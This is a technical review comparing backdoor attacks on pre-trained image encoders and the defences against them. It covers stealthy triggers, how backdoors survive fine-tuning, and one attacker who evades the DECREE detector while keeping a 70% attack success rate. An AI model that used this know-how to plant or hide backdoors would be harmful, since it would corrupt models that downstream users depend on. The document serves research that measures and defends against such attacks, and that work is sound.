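It does re-run INACTIVE, under the earlier name IMPERATIVE, as well as WaNet and CTRL. The figures are again ASRs in per cent.

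| Pre-training data | Downstream task | INACTIVE, own paper | INACTIVE in *DSBA* | CTRL in INACTIVE's paper | CTRL in *DSBA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 99.7 | 87.2 | 16.9 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 98.7 | 82.5 | 98.0 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.8 | 75.1 | 40.9 | 46.2 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 62.3 |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 98.0 | 79.5 | 8.2 | 63.0 |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 99.8 | 80.1 | 3.3 | 50.2 |

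INACTIVE scores 12 to 24 points lower in *DSBA*'s experiments than in its own paper. DSBA beats these re-run scores on all six pairs, but it beats INACTIVE's published scores on only one, by a tenth of a point. The earlier version of INACTIVE may have been weaker, or *DSBA*'s experimenters may have tuned it less carefully. CTRL scores higher in *DSBA*'s experiments than in INACTIVE's on most pairs, and its scores are also much more even. Only WaNet gets nearly the same results in both papers, and it fails in both.

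### Measuring what people can see

The papers compare each triggered image with its original. SSIM measures how well the image's structure is preserved, and 1 means nothing has changed. PSNR measures the size of the pixel changes in decibels, and higher values mean smaller changes. LPIPS compares the two images using a neural network trained to recognise pictures, and 0 means they are identical.

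Zhang, Wang and colleagues also asked five trained people to sort 100 images per attack, half of them triggered, into clean and triggered. An error rate of 50% is equivalent to guessing. The image scores in this table are averages over the three downstream tasks for CIFAR-10 encoders, and the error rates come from ImageNet images.

| Trigger | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | People's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
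| White square (BadEncoder, DRUPE) | 0.836 | 14.1 | 0.0769 | 6.4% |
| Kelvin filter | 0.496 | 16.2 | 0.1400 | 11.6% |
| CTRL | 0.903 | 32.4 | 0.0003 | 29.2% |
| INACTIVE | 0.963 | 35.9 | 0.0090 | 49.5% |
| DSBA | 0.967 | 31.1 | 0.0105 | not tested |

Image similarity scores don't always match how often people notice a trigger. CTRL's trigger has a much better LPIPS score than INACTIVE's, but people spotted it much more often. The Kelvin filter scores worse than a white square on both SSIM and LPIPS, but people spotted the square more often. With only five participants, small differences in the last column mean little, though 6% and 50% are clearly different.

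*DSBA* claims better scores, with an SSIM of 0.992 and a PSNR of 36.8, but the nine dataset pairs in its supplement average 0.982 and 33.2. The lowest scores, 0.925 and 23.2, are for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the pair the paper calls its default. Over the three tasks that INACTIVE's averages cover, the two attacks have about the same SSIM, and INACTIVE has a higher PSNR.

### Measuring what the features give away

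Tao and colleagues measure stealth in feature space with two scores. One is the distance $d/\sigma$ used in DRUPE's loss, which averages 12.27 for BadEncoder and 0.77 for DRUPE. The other is the average cosine similarity between triggered images, which is 0.96 for BadEncoder and 0.39 for DRUPE, compared with 0.31 for clean images under DRUPE.

INACTIVE presents the opposite result as a strength. It reports that the divergence between clean and triggered features rose from 12.8 after 10 epochs of the attack to 19.0 after 100, and takes this as a sign that the encoder recognises the trigger. By DRUPE's standard, the same separation is a weakness that a defender could use. The two papers therefore use "stealthy" for different properties, and neither attack has a published score on the other's measure of features.

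### What stealth costs

DRUPE's hiding of triggered images' features slightly lowers the attack success rate (ASR). With the CIFAR-10 encoder, adding all of DRUPE's loss terms lowered ASR by 2.1 points on GTSRB, 2.4 on STL-10 and 3.2 on SVHN compared with BadEncoder. Nearly all of the drop came from moving triggered images into the clean region, while spreading them out lowered ASR by at most 0.6 points. With the ImageNet encoder, there was no measurable drop.

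DRUPE lost more attack success in zero-shot classification with CLIP, where Tao and colleagues trained triggered images to match the sentence "a photo of a truck". Its attack success rate on STL-10 was 91.4%, compared with 99.5% for BadEncoder. Spreading out the embeddings of triggered images may push some of them closer to another class's sentence.

Removing any one of DSBA's four stealth terms changed the ASR by less than 0.2 points, while SSIM fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.29. A trade-off between stealth and attack success could still exist, because the ASR was already 99.67% and a weaker constraint had almost no room to raise it. Removing the perceptual term cut SSIM from 0.99 to 0.51, which is hard to reconcile with the method. That term appears only in the step that updates the encoder, and it compares the two images through a separate, fixed network, so as described it cannot affect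 the trigger. The code probably differs from the published description.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also removed INACTIVE's stealth term, and SSIM on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.99 to 0.10. They didn't report the ASR for that run, so the stealth term's effect on ASR is unknown.

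## What fine-tuning the encoder does to the backdoor

Nearly all the scores so far come from frozen encoders with a probe or a nearest-neighbour classifier on top. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights, where the backdoor sits. Published success rates after fine-tuning range from almost zero to 100%, and one attack scores much higher after fine-tuning than before. Few experiments score the same encoder both frozen and fine-tuned, so it is often unclear how much fine-tuning contributed to a low score.

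### Why clean images might erase a backdoor, or leave it alone

Write $\theta$ for the encoder's weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $L$ for the classification loss on one batch of clean labelled images. One step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L$. The features of a triggered image then move by about

$$f_{\text{after}}(x \oplus e) - f_{\text{before}}(x \oplus e) \approx -\eta\, J(x \oplus e)\,\nabla_\theta L,$$

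where $J(x \oplus e)$ holds the derivatives of that image's features with respect to the weights.

No image in the batch carries the trigger, so no term in $L$ depends on how the encoder represents triggered images. This is a reason to expect the backdoor to survive. But the encoder processes clean and triggered images with the same weights, so fine-tuning also shifts the features of triggered images, and not necessarily in the same way as the target class's features. The classifier's boundaries move too. After enough steps, the classifier may no longer assign triggered images to the target class.

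How far the features drift depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which is the number of epochs times the number of labelled images, divided by the batch size. With a frozen encoder, more labels tend to raise the ASR, as Saha and colleagues found with their probes. But with fine-tuning, more labels also mean more steps per epoch, and so more drift.

The choice of which layers to fine-tune can by itself determine whether the backdoor works. The Latent Backdoor Attack, which performed poorly compared with BadEncoder, relies on the user keeping the early layers frozen. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites a drop in the attack's ASR from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tunes every layer.

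### CTRL with the classifier alone and with the whole model

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* includes a direct comparison for CTRL on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the ASR.

| Trigger strength | Classifier only | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80.6%, 67.3% | 84.4%, 65.1% |
| 100 | 81.1%, 86.3% | 84.5%, 71.7% |

The paper calls the effect of fine-tuning modest, which fits the first row better than the second. Doubling the trigger's strength raised the backdoor's success rate by 19 points with a frozen encoder but by under 7 with a fine-tuned one.

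The paper doesn't give separate settings for the full-model runs. Its defaults for the classifier are 50 labelled images per class, 20 epochs and a batch size of 512. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 images, which fit into a single batch, so training would take only 20 weight updates. If the full-model runs used the same defaults, the encoder had little opportunity to lose the backdoor. The encoder did change, since clean accuracy rose by about four points, but the result is weak evidence about what happens when a user fine-tunes on all 50,000 labelled images.

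### The masked autoencoder

Saha and colleagues fine-tuned one kind of encoder, a masked autoencoder (MAE), which is trained to reconstruct images after three quarters of their patches are hidden. MAE did poorly with a linear probe on 1% of the labels, so they fine-tuned the whole model on that 1%, about 1,300 images.

Average false positives for the target class rose only from 13 with the clean encoder to 82 with the backdoored ones, or from 0.3% to 1.7% ASR. Counts for the ten targets ranged from 13 (vacuum cleaner) to 291 (gas mask, 5.9%). Average accuracy on triggered images over the ten pairs was 54.9% with the clean encoder and 55.0% with the backdoored ones, so unlike with the MSF encoder, the trigger did not generally send images to the wrong class. The backdoor seems almost absent for most targets, though the gas mask and pirate ship runs each lost four to five points of triggered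 accuracy.

Saha and colleagues offer two possible explanations and don't choose between them. One is that their attack depends on training the encoder to match two variants of an image, which MAE doesn't do. The other is that fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

The fine-tuning recipe in the paper's appendix could have either preserved or weakened the backdoor. It ran for 100 epochs but multiplied the learning rate by 0.65 with each layer further down, so the earliest layers learned at under 1% of the top rate. A backdoor that depended on those layers might have survived. But the recipe also included cutmix, which pastes a piece of one training image onto another and splits the label in proportion to area. A classifier trained that way may learn to give little weight to a small foreign square. This is a guess, but if it's right, cutmix would weaken a patch trigger even with no triggered images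 in the training set.

Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, poisoned the pre-training data of masked-image encoders in the same way, using 20 ImageNet classes. For the downstream tasks, they trained an added MLP layer, apparently with the encoder frozen. The ASR was still only 2.83 points above the clean baseline on CIFAR-10 and 13.78 points above it on STL-10. So the attack is weak on this type of encoder even when fine-tuning can't be the reason, which points towards the pre-training method as the cause.

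Shen and colleagues blame the masking, which can hide the trigger. A 50-pixel square, the size that Saha and colleagues used, touches at least 16 of MAE's 16×16-pixel patches, so the mask would hide all of it only about one time in a hundred, and the encoder would more often see about a quarter of it. When Shen and colleagues put nine copies of the trigger on each poisoned image, the ASR rose to 98.89% on CIFAR-10 and 97.74% on STL-10.

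The trigger's pattern also mattered. On STL-10, white squares got an ASR of 7.19%, while three of the coloured squares that Saha and colleagues also used got between 62.74% and 98.05%. Fine-tuning one of these nine-trigger encoders would show what happens to a working backdoor in a masked autoencoder. Saha and colleagues could have run a similar test on their BYOL encoders, which had a substantial ASR with a linear probe.

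### Six tasks, with every layer fine-tuned

*Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of scores after fine-tuning. Its attack, TransTroj, is an encoder injection whose trigger is a faint change to every pixel, of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker first optimises the trigger to move images towards the target class in the clean encoder, then trains the encoder to strengthen the effect.

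Wang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder, as well as encoders attacked by BadEncoder, for 20 epochs with all layers unfrozen. The table lists the ASRs in per cent, with the downstream tasks ordered by number of training images. Caltech 101 and Caltech 256 are collections of object photos in 101 and 256 categories.

| Downstream task | Training images | BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | BadEncoder, VGG-11 | BadEncoder, ViT | TransTroj, ResNet-18 | TransTroj, VGG-11 | TransTroj, ViT |
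|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 3,680 | 81.28 | 75.14 | 0.11 | 99.73 | 99.07 | 100 |
| Caltech 101 | about 6,900 | 1.04 | 58.99 | 0.06 | 98.68 | 93.95 | 99.36 |
| Caltech 256 | about 23,800 | 26.87 | 33.59 | 0.07 | 98.79 | 91.47 | 99.80 |
| GTSRB | 39,200 | 5.75 | 5.71 | 0.25 | 100 | 94.03 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9.81 | 9.64 | 0.09 | 100 | 99.51 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1.12 | 3.81 | 0.41 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

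These three encoders learned from ImageNet with labels, so they are not self-supervised.

With the VGG-11, BadEncoder's ASR falls from 75% to 59% to 34% as the training set grows, and then to single figures. Every task ran for the same number of epochs, so the larger tasks also had more weight updates, and the decline is consistent with drift. The ResNet-18 results fit this explanation less well because the ASR is 1% on Caltech 101, a small dataset. The target class also changes between tasks.

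The table doesn't include scores for the same BadEncoder encoders when frozen, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning lowered the scores. Jia and colleagues' high scores come from other encoders, so they can't serve as the baseline. An MLP probe on each frozen encoder in the table would have provided that baseline.

Fine-tuning probably did not erase the backdoor in the ViT, even though only 0.09% of triggered CIFAR-10 images got the target label. Judging by the 9.81% with ResNet-18, the CIFAR-10 scores include target-class images, which make up a tenth of the total. If the trigger had no effect, the ViT would give most of those images the target label, since it is right on 97.85% of clean images. The trigger probably sends images to some class the attacker didn't choose, as with BadEncoder's second truck photo.

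TransTroj's attack success rate (ASR) stays above 91% in every test. For one ResNet-18 carrying five backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class, the ASR was between 98.21% and 99.98% on five tasks. The ASR also hardly changed during fine-tuning. The largest fall was on Caltech 101, from 99.71% after the first epoch to 98.68% after the twentieth. NeuBA, an older attack that ties triggers to made-up feature vectors instead of photos, fell from 97.33% to 46.32% between the second and twelfth epochs on Caltech 256, so measuring it after only two epochs would have made it look durable.

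CLIP is the only self-supervised encoder in these experiments, and the only one with both frozen and fine-tuned scores. TransTroj's ASR was 100% on CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256, whether with zero-shot classification or a probe. (The paper calls it linear probing, but the classifier has two hidden layers.) After fine-tuning, the rates were 100%, 98.85% and 99.11%, respectively. CLIP was fine-tuned at a tenth of the learning rate used for ResNet-18, so this was a fairly gentle test. The backdoored encoder lost up to 1.7 points of clean accuracy under fine-tuning, compared with at most half a point with the probe.

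### The trigger's own share of the success

Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute TransTroj's durability to its trigger. If the clean encoder already represents a triggered image as similar to the target class, that similarity doesn't depend on the backdoor, so fine-tuning shouldn't remove it. Clean photos of the target class in the downstream data may even help preserve it.

They tested this by repeating the attack on ResNet-18 with other triggers. The target class was sunflower, which all three datasets contain. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent after fine-tuning.

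| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | 68.84 | 10.94 | 6.29 |
| Faint stripes | 1.43 | 90.61 | 74.69 |
| Random noise | 1.54 | 19.64 | 0.84 |
| Optimised for the target | 100 | 98.68 | 98.79 |

The patch works best on CIFAR-100 and the stripes work best on the two Caltech datasets, even though the target class is the same in every case. This may be partly because CIFAR-100's pictures are tiny and the Caltech images are ordinary photos. A test on CIFAR-100 alone would rank the patch far ahead of the stripes.

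The optimised trigger scores higher than both, but as with BLTO's, some of its success may not depend on the backdoor. Wang, Liu and colleagues don't report its score on a clean encoder fine-tuned for the same task. The other triggers' low scores can't replace that baseline, because they show only that backdoor training isn't enough without a suitable trigger.

The attack still needs a good reference input when the encoder is fine-tuned. TransTroj averages the features of ten reference photos. When Wang, Liu and colleagues used single photos of dogs instead, one photo gave an ASR of 6.43% because the fine-tuned classifier did not recognise it as a dog.

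### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues study attacks that stay dormant in the published encoder and become active when the user fine-tunes it on clean data. In these attacks, the attacker wants a low score before fine-tuning. Their own attack, Poison-then-Hide, assumes the attacker can guess the kind of downstream task and collect some labelled images for it, which is more than BadEncoder's attacker needs to know about the data.

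The Poison-then-Hide paper compares its attack with four earlier ones, measuring attack success rate (ASR) on the downstream dataset before and after fine-tuning all layers. Fine-tuning raised Poison-then-Hide's ASR by 57 points on average. With a CLIP encoder and RESISC, a dataset of aerial images in 45 classes, it lowered the ASR of the earlier attack FAB by 97.9 points and left the Latent Backdoor Attack's at 2%. So ASR on a frozen encoder is neither an upper nor a lower bound on ASR after fine-tuning.

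Most of this evidence again comes from encoders trained with labels. The ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet labels, and the name of the CLIP version suggests that its developers fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Jin and colleagues also tested DINOv2, which is self-supervised.

They report two success rates. The first is the usual ASR over all test images. The second, the flip rate, counts only images from other classes that the trigger itself moves to the target:

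$$\text{ASR}_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t,\; g(f(x_i)) \neq t,\; g(f(x_i \oplus e)) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the encoder and classifier after fine-tuning. The table gives both rates in per cent for ResNet-50. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, which the classifier labels as tumour or no tumour, and the target is "no tumour". UC Merced is another set of aerial pictures, with "parking lot" as the target. For both datasets, the user's test data differ from the data the attacker worked with.

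| Attack | Camelyon17, ASR | Camelyon17, flip rate | UC Merced, ASR | UC Merced, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 91.94 | 71.81 | 94.11 | 87.46 |
| Hibernated | 88.34 | 63.26 | 18.99 | 12.33 |
| FAB | 87.75 | 58.34 | 25.31 | 17.93 |
| Latent | 57.02 | 1.89 | 5.43 | 0.14 |

With two classes, the ordinary ASR can be badly misleading. The Latent Backdoor Attack has an ASR of 57% on Camelyon17, but its trigger flips fewer than 2% of the tumour images.

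The flip rate has its own ceiling, because an image that the classifier already assigns to the attacker's target class without the trigger can't count as a flip. If half the Camelyon17 test images have no tumour and all of these keep their label, Poison-then-Hide's ASR of 91.94% means that about 84% of the tumour images are labelled "no tumour" when the trigger is present. The flip rate is 71.81%, so the remaining 12 points are tumours that the classifier misses even without the trigger, which is consistent with its clean accuracy of 87.95%. The trigger causes only the flips, although a missed tumour is equally bad for the patient either way.

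On Camelyon17 the first three attacks are hard to separate, because the 95% confidence intervals for their flip rates over five runs are ±12 to ±18 points. On UC Merced, Poison-then-Hide leads by about 70 points.

### Counting objects instead of images

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it, so one triggered picture can contain several successes and several failures. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *SSL-OTA*, attacked detectors built on a ResNet-50 that MoCo had trained on ImageNet. They wanted the detector to label people as dogs when a small coloured square sits on the person. They define success per box:

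$$\text{ASR}_{\text{detection}} = \frac{\text{people whom the detector boxes and labels "dog" under the trigger}}{\text{people in the clean test set}}.$$

A box counts if the detector's confidence is above 0.5 and the area it shares with the correct box is more than half the area the two cover together. The denominator includes only people, so real dogs can't inflate the score. Detectors without a backdoor score almost zero.

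An attack counts as failed if the detector misses the person entirely, even though missing a pedestrian can be dangerous. If a detector finds only 80% of the people in a dataset, the attack success rate (ASR) can't be much above 80% unless the trigger makes people easier to find. ASR will therefore tend to be lower on datasets with many small, easily missed people, regardless of what the backdoor does.

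SSL-OTA adds measures based on average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects of a class and raises few false alarms. On clean images from VOC2007, a dataset with 20 object classes, average precision for "dog" was about 70%. On triggered images scored against the true labels, it fell below 2%, because every person labelled "dog" counts as a false alarm.

Wang, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers, but both versions of their attack poison the labelled fine-tuning data. The first version does only that, putting the trigger and the wrong label on 0.5% of the data. The second also starts from a backdoored encoder.

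| Dataset and detector | ASR, poisoned labels only | ASR, poisoned labels and backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|
| VOC2007, Fast R-CNN | 72.56% | 86.55% |
| MSCOCO, Fast R-CNN | 69.95% | 70.33% |
| MSCOCO, Mask R-CNN | 70.51% | 71.63% |

The backdoored encoder adds 14 points on VOC2007 and about one point or less on MSCOCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes. SSL-OTA does not include a run with the backdoored encoder and clean labels, which would show whether the encoder's backdoor survives fine-tuning by itself. Its attacker therefore controls part of the downstream labels, unlike the other attackers in this section. On clean images, the attacked Mask R-CNN detectors scored about five points lower in mean average precision than an unattacked one (53.45% and 53.97% against 58.71%), while the paper reports a loss of under 1% for most cases.

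*Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) comes closer to testing an encoder's backdoor on detectors, because the attacker embeds the backdoor in the pre-trained model and the backdoor carries over to two downstream tasks, object detection and instance segmentation (outlining each object pixel by pixel). The paper lists as a limitation that fine-tuning the encoder may weaken the backdoor somewhat.

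## Scoring an encoder without a downstream task, and after a defence

Every score so far needs a downstream task, but someone who has just downloaded an encoder may want to know whether it has a backdoor before choosing a task. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* introduced DECREE, a test that needs only the encoder. It gave the right answer for 439 of 444 encoders, though in later experiments it did no better than guessing in some settings. Defences from 2026 try to block the backdoor rather than detect it, and several bring the ASR below 10%. Some of them greatly reduce clean accuracy, and the experimenters mostly scored each attack on a single downstream dataset.

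### The smallest pattern that makes all features alike

BadEncoder's pull term gives all triggered images nearly the same features, and DECREE relies on this. On a backdoored encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between image features was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. On a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

The tester doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE searches for any pattern with the same effect. It adjusts the pattern's pixel values $p$ and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how strongly the pattern covers it. A stamped image is

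$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \|m\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_i'),\,f(x_j')\big) > 0.99$$

for batches of $N$ unlabelled clean images, with $\|m\|_1$ the sum of the mask's entries. (The paper's printed formula for $x'$ has the mask the other way round, which would reward covering the whole image. The version here matches the stated aim.)

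A pattern that hides the whole picture makes all images identical, so it meets the condition on any encoder. Encoders differ in how much of the picture the pattern has to hide. DECREE divides the size of the pattern it found by the largest possible size to get the PL1-norm, a number between 0 and 1. If the PL1-norm is below 0.1, DECREE classes the encoder as backdoored.

BadEncoder's white square covers 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so an exact copy of it would score 0.098, just under the threshold. The search can find a smaller pattern with a lower score if part of the square has the same effect. An encoder whose backdoor needed a trigger covering 15% of the image would pass as clean.

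The test covered 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, which were ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and versions of CLIP. DECREE caught 330 of the 333 and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of sentences about the digit one. The paper suggests that triggered images cluster less tightly when the target is several sentences than when it is one image. DECREE took 15 to 20 seconds per CIFAR-10 encoder, while training one downstream classifier took between 15 minutes and an hour. It also worked on CIFAR-10 encoders when the search used STL-10 images instead of the pre-training data.

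Because the experimenters had left out weaker image-target backdoors, the 330 is mostly a detection rate for backdoors that work almost perfectly.

### From a DECREE score to an ASR

Suppose the search finds a small pattern that brings the similarity between stamped images to 0.99. Two vectors of length one with that similarity are $\sqrt{2 - 2\times 0.99} \approx 0.14$ apart. Let $u$ be the normalised feature vector of one stamped image, and take a linear probe on normalised features. The probe prefers class $k$ to class $j$ for every image within that distance of $u$ if

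$$(w_k - w_j)\cdot u + (b_k - b_j) > 0.14\,\|w_k - w_j\|.$$

So on any downstream task, the probe gives all the stamped images the same label unless $u$ lies close to a boundary, but the score doesn't show which label. DECREE would presumably flag the encoder built on BadEncoder's second truck photo as easily as the one built on the default photo, though the ASR for "truck" was 0.23% with the second photo and 99.73% with the default.

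A high PL1-norm does not guarantee a low ASR either. An attack only needs triggered images to fall on the target class's side of the classifier's decision boundary, which they can do without resembling each other. DRUPE's triggered images had an average similarity of 0.39, but its ASR was above 96% on every main task.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* also tried an attacker who knows about DECREE and adds a penalty for similarity between triggered images. The PL1-norm rose to 0.14, so the encoder passed, while the ASR fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. The paper treats this as a sign of robustness, since the attacker has to give up some success. But a user who trusted the verdict would still have an encoder that sends 70% of triggered images to the attacker's class. (The target in this run was a digit from SVHN, yet the paper gives the ASR for STL-10, which has no digits, so one of the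 two is probably a slip.)

The recipient could instead train a classifier and scan it. Neural Cleanse, a standard scanner for ordinary classifiers, looks for the smallest pattern needed to move images into each class and flags the model if one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others. The DECREE paper tested Neural Cleanse and another scanner, ABS, on three classifiers built on the same backdoored encoder, whose backdoor target was an image of the digit one from SVHN.

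| Downstream task | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners find the backdoor only on the task that contains the target class. The two misses are a little surprising, because if all triggered traffic signs got the same wrong label, that class should be unusually easy to reach. Either the triggered images cluster near a decision boundary on those tasks and get several labels, or the scanners aren't very sensitive. Neural Cleanse barely exceeded its detection threshold on SVHN, where the ASR was 100%.

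### Detectors on other attacks and datasets

In the Noisy Alignment paper, Chen, Gui and colleagues ran DECREE on BadEncoder and reported the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a backdoored encoder a more suspicious score than a clean one. The AUC was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 but 0.52 on ImageNet-100, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Image size can't fully explain the gap, because DECREE correctly classified all 48 ImageNet encoders in its own paper's experiments. Attack strength doesn't explain it either, because BadEncoder's ASR in the same test setup was much lower on CIFAR-10, where detection was better, than on ImageNet-100.

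The DECREE paper itself reports that the method can miss CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image, and Saha and colleagues' attack.

*DEFUSE* compares detectors at a different job, sorting individual images into clean and triggered. Its own method trains an image generator to rebuild a picture from the suspect encoder's features. If the target class is banana, for example, a triggered photo of a dog might be rebuilt as a banana. The method then uses a trusted encoder, DINOv2, to compare the original and rebuilt pictures, and flags the image if their content differs too much. The defender needs no poisoned examples or knowledge of the attack, but needs a public image generator, a trusted encoder and a large set of photos to train the generator for each suspect encoder.

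The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Random guessing would give a score equal to the share of triggered images in the test, which appears to be half here. DBCL looks for unusual density around an image's features, and DeDe rebuilds images with a simpler decoder.

| Attack | ASR without defence | DECREE | DBCL | DeDe | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' attack | 51.2% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
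| CTRL | 63.6% | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 87.2% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Carlini and Terzis's attack | 95.2% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 84.1% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 99.8% | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP (an optimised patch for CLIP) | 88.9% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

In a test on Carlini and Terzis's attack alone, DECREE and DBCL would score as highly as DEFUSE. DRUPE is designed to be hard to detect in feature space, yet DBCL and DeDe detected it more easily than BadEncoder. This may be because DRUPE has a higher ASR, since a triggered image contains little to detect when the attack fails. DECREE's 0.48 on BadEncoder doesn't contradict its near-perfect record on whole encoders, because it wasn't designed to sort images.

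DEFUSE's precision depends on how common triggered images are. On BadEncoder it caught 93.4% of triggered images with a precision of 84.3%. If there were equal numbers of triggered and clean images, it also flagged about 17% of the clean ones. If only one image in a hundred carried the trigger, about 19 out of 20 flagged images would be clean. In a harder test, 1% of the data was poisoned and a defender could discard at most 10%. Only DBCL and DEFUSE then reduced the ASR to 10% or less, and only for Carlini and Terzis's attack.

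Detection rates vary just as much among scanners for ordinary classifiers. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, poisoned supervised classifiers as lightly as they could while keeping the attack effective. They counted a detection only if the scanner also named the right target class. On one patch attack, UNICORN's detection rate was 54% with 0.1% poisoning, compared with a published 95% with 5% poisoning. BTI-DBF's rate fell from 100% to 72%, and it also flagged every clean model. DECREE's detection rate may be inflated in the same way, because it was tested only on encoders with an ASR of 99%.

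Detection also varied with the dataset. A third scanner, MMBD, identified a chessboard trigger in 100% of trials on CIFAR-10, 10% on GTSRB and 28% on Tiny-ImageNet. Yang and colleagues modified it to ignore the features that normally mark each class, which raised the rates on both GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet to 48%. The classifier's architecture and the poisoning rate also changed between datasets, so the images may not be the only cause of the differences. Their method needs ten clean labelled images per class, which an encoder's recipient won't have before choosing a task.

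### Refusing suspicious images

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose *BackdoorIDS*, a filter that needs only the suspect encoder and the image under test. It cuts the image into 256 tiles and blanks them out one after another in random order, recording the features each time. The features of a clean image drift gradually, while those of a triggered image hardly move until the trigger stops working, and then jump. BackdoorIDS clusters the features from the first three quarters of the sequence and flags the image if they form more than one cluster. The clustering radius is ten times larger for CLIP-type encoders than for small ResNets, so the defender has to know roughly what kind of encoder is being tested.

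The table shows each score before and after the defence. For BadVision, an attack on the image encoder of the chatbot LLaVA-1.5, the first score measures caption quality.

| Attack | Encoder | Downstream data | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | SVHN | 79.1% → 65.7% | 99.5% → 4.5% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | GTSRB | 75.0% → 56.0% | 83.1% → 7.6% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.5% → 42.5% | 99.6% → 6.9% |
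| BadCLIP | CLIP, vision transformer | ImageNet | 61.4% → 46.9% | 100.0% → 4.1% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's encoder | image captions | 85.3 → 68.7 | 99.0% → 3.0% |

Huang and colleagues count every flagged image as a classification failure, so the accuracy and ASR they report after the defence follow almost directly from the filter's error rates. On SVHN, the filter flagged 17.4% of clean images, and 79.1% accuracy on the remaining 82.6% gives about 65%, close to the reported 65.7%. The ASR after the defence is close to the share of triggered images that the filter missed. With BadCLIP on the ResNet, both are 6.9%.

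DRUPE is the exception. The filter missed 17.3% of triggered images, but about half of those weren't classified as the target class. Huang and colleagues' counts for this run give a clean accuracy of about 64% and an ASR of 8.4% after the defence, while the table lists 56.0% and 7.6%. They don't explain the difference.

Whether the loss of accuracy matters depends on what happens to flagged images. If a person reviews them, that person has extra work on about a fifth of all images. If the system discards them, the user loses 13 to 19 points of accuracy to block a trigger that may never appear.

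### Repairing the features

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of defence, which keeps every image and corrects its features. Large encoders tend to arrange the same images in similar ways, even when trained separately, so disagreement between a suspect encoder and trusted ones is a warning sign. The team trained a network on clean photos to learn how the suspect encoder's features normally relate to those of two public encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. At test time, the network can score the disagreement or move the suspect features towards values consistent with those of the other two.

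They attacked a vision transformer trained with DINO, using seven attacks that included CTRL, BLTO, BadEncoder, DRUPE and Noisy Alignment. They scored the encoder with a linear probe on ImageNet's thousand classes. On average, the defence lowered the ASR from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised triggered accuracy from 0.60% to 66.49%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.47%. For two attacks on CLIP, scored by zero-shot classification, the defended encoder had an ASR of 0.00%, a triggered accuracy of 54.80% and a clean accuracy of 64.03%.

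These are the best combined scores of the three 2026 defences. They include triggered accuracy, and most of the triggered images got their correct labels back. But the corrected features draw on two strong encoders that the defender already trusts. Some of the recovered accuracy may come from DINOv2, and a user who hasn't yet built a classifier could use DINOv2 instead. The team also trained the correcting network on ImageNet photos, the same kind of images as in the downstream test, so it could do worse on traffic signs or satellite pictures.

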